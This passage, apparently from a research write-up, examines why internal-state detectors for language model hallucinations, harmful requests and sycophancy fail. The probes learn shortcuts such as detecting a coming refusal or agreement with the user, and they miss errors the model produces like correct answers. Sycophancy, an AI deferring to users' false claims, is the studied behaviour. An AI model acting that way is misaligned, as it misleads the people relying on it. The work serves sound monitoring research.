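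To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detection methods distinguished the unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but their AUROCs for the associated errors were only 0.48–0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. The similarity in attention partly results from how the errors were classified, but these other interventions are independent evidence that the model produces associated errors and correct answers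 in much the same way.

This problem is more serious for popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A detector would therefore look much better if it were tested mostly on obscure people than if it were tested on the people users are most likely to ask about.

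### Detectors that learn the reply

These results show a practical risk in training detectors on replies. Suppose a developer trains a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and uses it to detect harmful requests. In most of the training data, harmful requests and refusals occur together, so the probe can score well by detecting that the model is about to say "Sorry". It will raise false alarms on harmless requests the model refuses and miss harmful ones the model answers.

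Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the hidden states that group by harmfulness instead. On harmful requests phrased to persuade the model to comply, the detector was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. This shows that hidden states can be useful for detecting harmful requests, but not how much better this detector is than a probe trained on refusals, which would be the more direct comparison.

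Sycophancy detectors can make the same mistake by learning whether a reply repeats the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Vennemeyer and colleagues' data. The replies follow a template, and most of the difference between them is in the final answer word. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the others. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the others and tie with the rest, which gives

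AUROC = 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86

The best probe scored 0.976 on new examples of the same kind, well above this figure, but only 0.879 on arithmetic questions. If the arithmetic set had a similar mix of replies, it did barely better there than a probe that had learned nothing about sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses only replies that agree with the user, with false claims in one group and true claims in the other. A probe therefore can't tell the groups apart by detecting agreement, but it could still do so by detecting false claims rather than deference. Including replies that disagree with the user would help to rule out both shortcuts. To label the cause itself, researchers could ask each question with and without the user's opinion and count an answer as deference only if the opinion changed it.

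Training a model to decline when it would otherwise invent an answer runs into a similar problem. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline on unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers, and it declined in 82% of cases. With associated errors, it declined in only 33%. The training examples labelled these answers as wrong, but the model had produced them in nearly the same way as its correct ones.
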